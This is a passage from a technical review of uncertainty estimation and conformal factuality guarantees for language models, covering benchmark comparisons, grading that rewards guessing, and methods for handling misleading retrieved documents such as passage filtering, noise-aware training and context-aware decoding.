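| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

Let N be the event that at least one claim survives and S the event that every surviving claim is supported. Then

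P(S) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) × P(S | N)

For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, this gives roughly 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89 = 0.98, which is above the 95% target. But 83% of the responses are blank, and only about 89% of the rest are fully supported. That is below the target, though still better than the 65% for unfiltered responses. In two cases in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), only 78% and 72% of the non-empty responses were fully supported.

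The small calibration set and the crude score probably made the deletion worse. With 30 labelled questions and a 95% target, k is 30, so the threshold is the highest V in the calibration set, and a single high-scoring false claim sets it for every other response. The score multiplied a passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, using general-purpose embeddings, and took the highest product over all passages. Hoche and colleagues found that such embeddings give high similarity even to answers that differ in the key fact, so a false claim on the right topic may score as well as a true one. This may be why a much newer model did no better than Llama 3.1 8B.

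Better scores let the filter keep more claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, learned a weighted combination of four scores for medical questions. Filtering with this combination at a 90% target kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for Mohri and Hashimoto's sampling score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat language models as scorers, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

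The other option is to lower the target. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. With a 90% target, the filter deleted nearly the whole response, while with a 63% target it kept nearly all of it. Their method chooses a level for each question that should preserve at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level to the user. The guarantee is then a form of calibration. For example, of the responses issued at levels between 70% and 80%, 70% to 80% contain no false claims. This is more informative than a nearly empty response, but a 63% chance of containing no errors is low for medical advice.

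Chen and colleagues propose reporting the share of non-empty responses, the accuracy of those responses, and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. The last measure seems the most important, because a filter could keep ten true sentences and delete the one the user wanted. Filtering also cannot add a correct claim that the model left out.

### Average and conditional guarantees

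The 90% in a conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over questions. A developer has only one calibration set, and its threshold may cover less than 90% of new questions. With 99 independently drawn calibration questions and α = 0.1, true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 questions, which usually gives coverage between 88% and 92%. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores. It covers less than 95% of new cases if all 30 scores fall in the lowest 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

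More labels don't solve the problem of averaging over questions. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. Sets that always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one have exactly 90% coverage. In symbols, the guarantee is

P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where C(X) is the set for question X and Y is the correct answer. Someone with a particular question x would prefer

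P(Y in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x

If the groups are fixed in advance, the developer can get the stronger guarantee by computing a separate threshold from each group's labelled questions. The proof then applies within each group. Cherian and colleagues used a more flexible version of this method on biographies, grouped by how often the subject's Wikipedia page had been viewed. With a single threshold, error rates varied with the subject's popularity. Their method brought the rates close to the target in each group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. But every group needs its own labels, and a group can meet the target on average while a subgroup within it does not.

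Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for individual questions, such as 90% coverage on every question whatever the true distribution of questions and answers.

1. Take a question x that has zero probability of appearing in the labelled data, and any answer y, however absurd.
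2. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in that, with a tiny probability ε, a draw yields question x with y as its correct answer. In that world, the set for x must contain y at least 90% of the time.
3. With probability at least 1 − nε, n labelled examples from the second world include none of these special draws and look just like real data. The procedure cannot distinguish the two worlds, so in the real one the set for x must also contain y with probability at least 0.9 − nε.
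4. Since ε can be as small as we like, that probability must be at least 0.9.

Since the answer y was arbitrary, each possible answer has to be in the set at least 90% of the time. A procedure that ignored the data and returned all possible answers 90% of the time and none otherwise would do as well.

The theorem assumes that no exact question ever repeats, but the argument works almost unchanged for any question much rarer than one in n, which includes nearly all questions in open-ended use. Avoiding the theorem's conclusion requires an assumption about how questions are related, for example that a model makes similar errors on similar questions. Such an assumption may be reasonable, but the labelled data cannot guarantee that it holds for a particular question.

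## What comparisons of uncertainty methods show

Conformal guarantees are useful only with a good uncertainty score. The best score differs across the large comparisons, depending on answer length, model strength and how the researchers decide which answers are right.

### Short outputs and long ones

LM-Polygraph is an open-source library of uncertainty scores. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 31 scores on two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The tasks were trivia, questions about a conversation, multiple-choice exams, school mathematics, translation and summarisation. The table gives the prediction–rejection ratio (1 for perfect ranking, 0 for random) for five of the scores, by output length in characters.

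| Score | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Degree measure with NLI | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

Token probabilities did best on outputs of one or two characters, most of which are probably the letters of multiple-choice options. For a single letter, sampling ten answers gives only a rough estimate of a probability the model has already computed. Measures of agreement were clearly better on long outputs. But the longest outputs came from different tasks than the shortest, so the table can't show that length itself caused the difference.

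The degree measure's lead may also be inflated. The benchmark rated outputs with AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. The degree measure compares samples with an NLI model trained for much the same job, so the two could make the same mistakes. On translation, the NLI-based measures were clearly best under AlignScore, but no measure was clearly best when Vashurin and colleagues used COMET, a metric built for translation.

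P(True) was mostly no better than chance, although Kadavath and colleagues found it worked well in larger models. In tuned models that output only text, stated confidence did worse than agreement measures on trivia and conversation questions but better on multiple-choice exams.

For biographies, the benchmark scored each claim separately, and GPT-4 labelled the claims as supported or unsupported. The best method was claim-conditioned probability, which replaces individual tokens with alternatives from the model and checks whether the claim's meaning changes, so uncertainty about wording has little effect on the result. Its AUROC was 0.74 on English biographies generated by Mistral 7B, compared with 0.65 for sequence probability. It also did best in Arabic and Russian, but in Chinese it tied with P(True) at 0.61.

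### Eighty models on one exam

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared fewer methods on many more models. They tested 80 models, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam of about 12,000 questions. Each model wrote a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with instructions to hedge if it was unsure. They took three confidence measures from each response: the stated number, the average token probability, and "judged hedging", which is another model's rating of how certain the response sounded.

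Judged hedging had the best average ECE and AUROC, by roughly 10%. Part of its lead in AUROC comes from small models, which often ignore the requested format. The judge rates such responses as uncertain, and many of them are also wrong, so the score ranks answers well without measuring the model's doubt. In several stronger models, the confidence number the model stated ranked answers better than judged hedging did. Its AUROC was 0.776 against 0.741 in DeepSeek-R1, and 0.790 against 0.774 in Grok 3.

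Tao and colleagues left sampling methods out of the main comparison because of the computation they require, but tested agreement among ten extra samples on the Qwen3 models.

| Confidence | ECE, 0.6B | ECE, 8B | ECE, 32B | AUROC, 0.6B | AUROC, 8B | AUROC, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.663 | 0.320 | 0.228 | 0.526 | 0.712 | 0.689 |
| Token probability | 0.579 | 0.363 | 0.149 | 0.570 | 0.572 | 0.688 |
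| Judged hedging | 0.356 | 0.299 | 0.218 | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.705 |
| Sample agreement | 0.334 | 0.226 | 0.082 | 0.628 | 0.734 | 0.817 |

Agreement had the lowest ECE at every size and the highest AUROC from 8 billion parameters up. The paper calls the gain in AUROC marginal, which is true at 8 billion parameters but not at 32 billion.

The study also found that reasoning before answering improves calibration, but missing data weaken this result. On average, the analysis excluded 17% of responses because a program could not extract an answer or a confidence from them. Reasoning models sometimes ran out of tokens before they answered, presumably most often on hard questions. That may be why the fairly small Phi-4-reasoning has a higher measured accuracy (91.5%) than DeepSeek-R1 (84.6%).

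Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning a base model into an assistant raised the ECE of its answer probabilities, while Tao and colleagues found that such tuning lowered ECE. The two teams measured different things, because Tao and colleagues averaged token probability over the whole response, including the explanation.

### Four methods on one small model

Hobelsberger and colleagues compared stated confidence, sequence probability, sample agreement and CoCoA, which multiplies sequence probability by sample agreement. They tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on 310 to 1,000 questions per dataset. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, SQuAD has questions about a supplied passage, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

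| Dataset | Stated once | Stated in five samples | Sequence probability | Sample agreement | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.183 / 0.646 | 0.146 / 0.646 | 0.203 / 0.673 | not tested | 0.160 / 0.687 |
| SQuAD | 0.124 / 0.573 | 0.118 / 0.722 | 0.122 / 0.836 | 0.149 / 0.758 | 0.062 / 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.309 / 0.700 | 0.216 / 0.645 | 0.147 / 0.841 | 0.134 / 0.793 | 0.167 / 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.335 / 0.548 | 0.129 / 0.775 | 0.104 / 0.838 | not tested | 0.081 / 0.786 |

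CoCoA led on both ECE and answer ranking only on SQuAD, although the paper concludes that it is the most reliable method overall. On mathematics, CoCoA had the best ECE, but sequence probability ranked answers better with a tenth of the computation or less. The ECE figures for both methods also benefit from rescaling with values from the test set.

The comparisons agree on some points. When a small model states its confidence as a single number, that number ranks answers poorly. Token probability is hard to beat when the answer is short and the probability covers only the answer. Measuring agreement between sampled answers is worth the extra computation mainly on longer outputs and in models large enough to answer fairly well.

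### When the grader shares the score's bias

All these rankings rely on an automatic grader to decide which answers are right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty scores with seven graders, on four models and four datasets. The ranking of the scores changed with the grader, partly because of answer length.

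One common grader, ROUGE-L F1, measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. If the reference is a single word and the answer has n words including that one, precision is 1/n, recall is 1, and

F1 = 2 / (n + 1)

"Paris" scores 1, while "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5. Sequence probability also tends to fall as answers get longer, so long answers get lower values from both the score and the grader.

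For example, suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, with 30 right in each group. The grader judges the short answers correctly but marks every long one as wrong, so it accepts 30 answers and rejects 70. One score depends only on length, giving 0.9 to every short answer and 0.1 to every long one. Another is perfect, giving 0.9 to all 60 right answers and 0.1 to all 40 wrong ones.

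| | True AUROC | AUROC with this grader |
|---|---|---|
| Length-only score | 0.5 | 50/70 + ½ × 20/70 = 0.86 |
| Perfect score | 1 | 40/70 + ½ × 30/70 = 0.79 |

The useless score beats the perfect one because the grading mistakes are related to the score. Santilli and colleagues prove that unrelated mistakes would only pull both results towards 0.5. In their experiments, counting an answer's tokens or characters did about as well as real uncertainty scores under the word-overlap and embedding graders, but came last under language-model graders. The language-model graders also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. They are the better choice, but they could share other biases with a score, such as favouring a certain writing style when the score is based on hedging.

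### What the metrics and test questions leave out

ECE's dependence on its bins affects real results. Abbasli and colleagues computed both ECE and a smoothed version that averages over nearby confidences instead of using fixed bins. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o with one prompt and Qwen2.5-7B with another both had an ECE of 0.310, but their smoothed errors were 0.157 and 0.286. The grading relied on word overlap and exact matches, so the absolute levels mean little, but both measures used the same grades. But Tao and colleagues got much the same results when they repeated their analysis with bins that adapt to the distribution of scores.

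AUROC does not reflect the level of the scores or how often the model is right. In the 80-model study, judged hedging had an AUROC of 0.754 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.748 for GPT-4.1, although Gemma answered 17.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 79.1%. A user who filtered both models' answers by the same rule would be left with very different shares of correct answers.

Most test sets also leave out questions with several right answers. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 papers on uncertainty methods and the 22 benchmarks that at least two of those papers used. Only one of these benchmarks, AmbigQA, was designed to include ambiguous questions. Semantic entropy therefore looks better on these benchmarks than it would on ambiguous questions, where Tomov and colleagues found that it performed close to chance.

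The mix of errors matters too. AUROC picks a wrong answer at random, so the overall figure is an average over the kinds of error in the dataset, weighted by how common they are. If r is the share of wrong answers that the model repeats every time,

AUROC = r × AUROC(repeated errors) + (1 − r) × AUROC(varying errors)

Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC of roughly 0.5 for an agreement score on repeated errors and roughly 0.9 on varying ones. A score with exactly those values would have an overall AUROC of 0.82 on a dataset where a fifth of the errors are repeated and 0.58 on one where four fifths are.

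Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separate expressed uncertainty, such as "I don't know", from confident errors. They divide confident errors by whether any rephrasing of the question or change of settings gets a right answer. If none does, they call the error a confabulation, a word that Farquhar and colleagues use for nearly the opposite, an arbitrary error that changes between samples. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published hallucination detectors on two models, the detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. This exposes a flaw in many tests of such detectors, which count "I don't know" as a wrong answer and so give detectors credit for finding responses that already express uncertainty.

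### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Ordinary accuracy benchmarks have a related fault. They usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know", as it does under the correctness-only reward in reinforcement learning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a rubric under which "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contained false statements. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests therefore encourage it to guess.

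Their remedy is to choose a confidence target t, state it in the instructions, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (the paper misprints it as 2) and 9 for t = 0.9.

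The results of Hobelsberger and colleagues, who kept only the answers with a CoCoA score above 0.8, show how much the grading rule matters. The table gives the average points per question under both rules, calculated from their figures with rejected answers treated as "I don't know".

| Dataset | Share answered | Accuracy: all → kept answers | 1 or 0 points: answer all → filter | Penalty of 3: answer all → filter |
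|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 33% | 79% → 91% | 0.79 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.21 |
| SQuAD | 72% | 89% → 96% | 0.89 → 0.69 | 0.56 → 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 53% | 61% → 87% | 0.61 → 0.46 | −0.57 → 0.26 |
| GSM8K | 39% | 68% → 89% | 0.68 → 0.35 | −0.28 → 0.22 |

Filtering looks harmful on every dataset under the usual rule and helpful on every dataset with the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of grading is a main reason why hallucinations persist through post-training. They prove that guessing is the best strategy under such grading, but they do not measure how many hallucinations the grading causes. Announcing a penalty may change little by itself, since Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that several leading models almost never abstained even when errors carried heavy penalties. The stronger argument for the proposal is that it would give developers a reason to train models to abstain.

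### Evidence on newer chatbots

Most models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. The newest is GPT-5.2, which later models have surpassed. When Abbasli and colleagues had GPT-5.2 express its confidence in words, AUROC was 0.595 on TriviaQA and 0.648 on Natural Questions. The grading was crude, so these figures are weak evidence even about that model.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a more recent independent test by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, looks at chatbots as the public uses them. Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff checked the responses to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation connected with the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots gave outdated information as current, or presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom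 as if they applied everywhere. Such answers give readers no sign that anything is wrong. Because staff checked only 22 questions, the test is more useful for identifying kinds of mistakes than for estimating how often they occur.

### Judging scores by the decisions people make

Devic and colleagues object to ranking methods by ECE or AUROC. Researchers usually justify confidence scores by saying that they help people decide when to trust a model, but few test this. The benchmarks also differ greatly from ordinary use. Of the 22 benchmarks, 15 were multiple-choice or had a fixed set of labels, and none involved decisions with serious consequences. In one collection of real chatbot conversations, only 6.3% of requests were factual questions.

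One proposed test compares how well people decide alone, with a model's advice, and with the advice plus a measure of its uncertainty. Better calibration doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. One possible reason is that people give advice too little weight, and exaggerated confidence corrects for this. Most of this evidence comes from older predictive models, which give a number without an explanation, and people may react differently to fluent text. Exaggerating confidence on purpose would also be risky, because users who discovered it might stop trusting the scores.

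The critique does not cover systems that act on scores automatically, and Devic and colleagues accept that ECE and the Brier score may be useful for filtering. Even for filtering, simpler figures would often be more informative. A hospital choosing a system can use the fact that it answers 53% of questions and gets 87% of those right, but can do little with an AUROC of 0.84. The first two figures need no bins and reflect both the level of the scores and the accuracy of the model. Kalai and colleagues suggest a similar test at several confidence targets, checking whether a model answers less often and more accurately as the target rises. The threshold has to be chosen on questions outside the test set, though, and the 0.8 cutoff for CoCoA was applied to scores rescaled on the test set.

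## Filtering, training and decoding against misleading documents

A confidence threshold can hold back a wrong answer but can't supply the right one. When misleading documents cause the error, developers can filter the documents before the model reads them, train the model to resist them, or change how it picks each word. Each method assumes something about which sources to trust, and most work only on documents that fit that assumption.

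### What misleading documents do to accuracy

Even irrelevant passages reduce accuracy. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added 30% distracting passages to the documents for Llama 3 8B. With ordinary prompting, the share of answers that exactly matched the recorded one fell by 18.4 percentage points. Retrieving more passages can therefore make answers worse. *ReFilter* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) found that as a system retrieved more passages, accuracy peaked and then fell, even though the chance of including the right evidence kept rising.

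When passages are related to the question but insufficient to answer it, models tend to answer anyway. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, included 128 such questions in a test of four open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The F1 score for refusals, which falls with both unjustified and missed refusals, was at most 0.03 with a 40-word prompt and at most 0.43 with a prompt of nearly 2,000 words that spelled out the rules. When they told three of the models to write notes on each passage before answering, those models refused none of the 128 questions.

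*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of false passages with RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. For example, the question of when Michael Jordan was born has two valid answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. On average, a question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 passages, of which 1.7 are false or irrelevant. A response is correct only if it gives every valid answer and no false one. Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 25%. In a controlled version, each question had two valid answers and one passage for each. Llama's accuracy fell by 46% when the researchers added up to three passages in which a plausible wrong name or date replaced the right one.

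Documents that contradict each other can be worse than no documents, depending on the model. On 1,000 questions with one right answer and contradictory documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 31% from stored knowledge alone and 21% with the documents. Llama 3.3 70B scored 27% either way, and Qwen2.5-72B improved from 26% without the documents to 39% with them.

The largest effect comes from a false passage that contradicts something the model knows. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected facts that each model got right in three differently worded questions, then supplied a passage with a wrong name in place of the right one. For three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 72–92% without the passage to 1–5% with it. When asked for the capital of France alongside a passage naming Lyon, the models answered Lyon. These were small base models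 that saw only one passage, so larger assistants with several sources may do better.

### Filtering passages before generation

One remedy is to have a language model grade every passage first. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to label each passage supportive, contextual or irrelevant, extract any information relevant to the question, and rate its confidence in the label. The model then checks its notes for gaps and contradictions, writes a new search query, and repeats the process for up to five rounds. It keeps the notes on irrelevant passages as a record of unsuccessful searches.

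On Natural Questions, this system had a word-overlap F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.43 for ordinary retrieval. Dong and colleagues report only a marginal loss when randomly chosen documents made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the retrieved set. But random documents are the easiest noise to recognise, because they are usually about something else. The system accepts any passage it has graded supportive unless another such passage contradicts it, so it would probably give its top grade to a lone false passage on the right subject. Some of the gain on ordinary evidence may come from the extra searches.

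ReFilter filters single tokens and keeps the passages out of the prompt. A small encoder turns three passages of up to 256 tokens each into one vector per token, in the same format as the language model's activations. For the vector C_j of token j, the gate is

γ_j = σ(w · [C_j ; h] + b)

where h is the model's activation at the last token of its input, the square brackets join the two vectors end to end, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, as in a probe. ReFilter multiplies each vector by its gate and by a learned weight μ_j for its position, then adds the normalised total to the activation in a late layer:

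h′ = h + α × LayerNorm(Σ μ_j γ_j C_j)

Training adjusts the encoder, the gate and the scaling factor α to make correct answers more probable, with a small penalty for open gates. The language model's weights stay fixed.

The gate can favour some tokens over others, but it cannot directly exclude a wholly irrelevant set of passages, because the normalisation rescales the total to a standard size. If every passage is useless and all the gates shrink by the same factor, the model receives practically the same update as before.

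The benefit also depends on training data that resemble the test. The table gives average F1 over four question-answering datasets.

| Model | Passages in the prompt | ReFilter, trained on the same dataset | ReFilter, trained on general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 27.9 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.3 | 36.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7 | 25.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.3 | 37.1 | 34.2 |

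With general training, two of the four models did no better than with ordinary prompting. Training on the same dataset did not lower the average score on ordinary retrieved evidence, although the smallest model dropped from 29.1 to 25.3 on HotpotQA. Gating tokens instead of whole passages raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by about one point.

To test robustness, Chen and colleagues replaced 33% or 66% of the retrieved text with passages from medical Wikipedia articles, and ReFilter lost less accuracy than the other methods. Medical passages are again an easy kind of noise to filter out for general-knowledge questions. They did not test false passages, which the gate is unlikely to catch because it learns only which text tends to help produce the recorded answer.

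CARE-RAG, the system in *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025), summarises the evidence and brings in stored knowledge as a check. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers several times without documents, with instructions to make each answer differ from the earlier ones.
2. The same model extracts the relevant claims from the retrieved passages.
3. A 3-billion-parameter model, trained on conflict labels from DeepSeek-V3, compares the two sets of notes. It outputs 1 for a conflict or 0 for none, with a short explanation. This is the conflict report.
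4. The main model reads both sets of notes and the report, then writes the answer.

The system relies mainly on the passages unless there is a conflict, in which case the main model has to choose which answer to use. For the France question, the report could list Paris from stored knowledge and Lyon from the passage, but it contains no outside evidence to show which is correct.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama on Natural Questions, the method reached 63.9% accuracy, compared with 40.3% for ordinary retrieval and 59.7% for the best competing system. Ordinary retrieval is a suspiciously weak baseline, since its five passages raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the 39.9% the same model scored without documents. Removing the conflict report lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.6 points on Natural Questions and 1.5 on TriviaQA, and Mistral 7B's by 3.7 and 0.6. The test without the extraction step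 is harder to use. Its scores are identical to those for answering without documents, so it seems to have removed the passages altogether.

*Rethinking All Evidence* varies the number of passages from 5 to 25 and finds that accuracy levels off after 15 to 20, but it does not fix the share of bad passages or report results for clean ones separately. Its manual check of 1,000 Natural Questions items found 240 recorded answers that needed correcting, mostly because they were out of date. With the original answers, a model that followed a current passage would be marked wrong on many of those questions. The study corrected the answers for all the systems it compared.

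### Training on useful and useless passages

Noise-aware training changes the model itself by training it on questions paired with a mixture of useful and useless passages. The target is always the right answer, so the model can lower its loss by learning which passages to ignore. RAAT (2024) adapts the mixture to whatever noise the model currently handles worst. In the test by Ye and colleagues with 30% distracting passages, RAAT's accuracy fell 9.5 points from its own score on clean evidence, compared with a fall of 18.4 points for ordinary prompting. These drops don't show whether the training lowered accuracy on clean evidence.

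Ye and colleagues' method, TCR, lost 7.2 points, or 6.1 when combined with RAAT. TCR trains only 20 prompt vectors and some small networks, which supply the language model with three numbers: how closely the passage matches the question in topic, whether the two agree factually, and how likely the model is to know the answer already. The factual score is puzzling because its formula compares the passage with the question, and a question such as "When did the bridge open?" contains no year that a passage could contradict.

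The estimate of what the model already knows is easier to interpret. The model switched from its own answer to the passage's about 42% of the time when the estimate was below 0.3, compared with 4% when it was above 0.7. TCR therefore relies on stored knowledge when the model appears to have the answer, which helps against false passages but could also keep the model from correcting outdated knowledge.

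Mishra and colleagues train the model to write an assessment of the passages before answering. It labels each passage as supporting, partially supporting or irrelevant, then classifies the relationship among the passages as no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation. It then either answers with citations or refuses. Training on about 940 examples raised the refusal F1 from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83 in all four models. On the whole test, 17% of the questions were unanswerable, so always answering would be the right choice 83% of the time. The trained models chose correctly between answering and refusing 93% to 98% of the time.

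This made some models worse on answerable questions. With the 40-word prompt, the share of responses that reached the recorded answer fell from 76% to 69% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 63% for Mistral 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B was unchanged. With the longest prompt, that share rose in all four models. Training on the same examples without the written judgments gave worse results on every measure under the short prompt, so the judgments seem to help, but they made the output about ten times longer.

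The models are trained to rely only on the supplied documents. The labels describe whether those documents support an answer, regardless of whether they are true, and Mishra and colleagues leave the model's stored knowledge out of the task. Only 20 of the training examples and 37 of the 736 test questions involve misinformation. The results are therefore good evidence that training can teach a model to recognise insufficient passages, but weak evidence that it can teach a model to recognise false ones.

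### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding needs no training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it for models that ignored their documents. A LLaMA model with a passage listing Argentina's three World Cup wins still answered "Two", which had been right when its training data were collected. At each step, the method runs the model with and without the documents and combines the logits:

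adjusted logit = (1 + a) × (logit with documents) − a × (logit without documents)

In terms of probabilities, before rescaling so that they sum to 1, this is

p_with^(1 + a) / p_without^a

Setting a to 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose that the model is choosing between answers A and B, and a is 1.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with documents | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability without documents | 0.2 | 0.8 |
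| p_with² / p_without | 0.36 / 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The documents changed the odds of A against B from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of 6. With a = 1, the method multiplies the odds by 6 again, which gives 9:1, or a probability of 0.9 for A. With a = 0.5, the probability of A would be 0.79.

The adjustment helps in the World Cup example, where A is "three" and B is "two". But the formula doesn't depend on whether the passage is true, so if A is "Lyon" and B is "Paris", the same adjustment raises the probability of the wrong answer to 0.9. It can also change a right answer to a wrong one. For example, if a false passage raises the probability of "Lyon" from 0.1 to only 0.4, the model still prefers "Paris" before the adjustment. The adjusted values are 0.16 / 0.1 = 1.6 for "Lyon" and 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4 for "Paris", which gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.8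 after normalization.

The original evidence for the method comes partly from NQ-Swap, a test that rewards this behaviour. It takes passages that answer a question, replaces the answer with a random name of the same kind, and counts the replacement as correct. With a = 1, the accuracy of LLaMA 30B on this test rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, which means the model followed the passages more faithfully but also repeated more false statements. With unaltered passages, its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, which is a real improvement. The two FLAN-T5 models, whose training had included these questions, lost 1.5 and 3 points on the unaltered passages.

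Jiang and colleagues retested the method on somewhat newer base models, grouping questions by what each model knew. The arrows show the change from ordinary decoding with the passage to context-aware decoding with a = 1, and the figures are exact-match percentages.

| Model | Model wrong, passage right | Model right, passage false | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 → 21.8 | 4.5 → 0.8 | 64.8 → 21.3 |
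| Mistral 7B | 91.3 → 70.5 | 5.3 → 0.3 | 82.8 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 → 25.8 | 1.0 → 0.3 | 86.0 → 36.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 → 66.0 | 1.8 → 0.5 | 93.8 → 72.5 |

The method lowered scores everywhere, including in the first column, which is the situation it was built for. One reason is that these models already follow their documents most of the time, so there is little to correct. Another is that the adjustment also applies to words unrelated to the conflict. Llama 3 gave the right answer and then kept copying the passage, while Qwen stopped too early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Exact matching exaggerates these errors, but word-overlap scores also fell sharply.

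*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that very rare words cause a further problem. If the documents raise a word's probability from 0.000001 to 0.002, its value at a = 1 is 0.002² / 0.000001 = 4, which exceeds the 1.8 for answer A. The usual safeguard is to consider only words that have a high enough probability with the documents. The rare-word problem seems to be why Mistral's output sometimes degenerated into rows of underscores and website boilerplate.

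Later versions vary the strength of the adjustment. AdaCAD weakens it wherever the model's predictions with and without the passage are similar. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, AdaCAD did much less damage than the original method, but it never beat ordinary decoding when the model was wrong and the passage right, or when the passage was false. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) adjusts the strength to the severity of the conflict, with the stated aim of making the model follow the passage over outdated or mistaken memory. CoCoA, a decoder by Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), uses several signs of conflict and confidence. It is unrelated to the uncertainty score of the same name.

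These decoders all favour the documents. Jiang and colleagues' decoder instead favours whichever prediction is more confident, which raised accuracy on false passages to between 16% and 33%. Most false passages still misled the models, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 12 points on Natural Questions with correct passages. A decoder needs to be tested on helpful, false and irrelevant passages together, because a test with only one kind can reward it for always following or always ignoring the passages. *CUB* (2025) tests 11 models on all three kinds, and one of its datasets contains them in equal shares.

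### Resolving a conflict or reporting it

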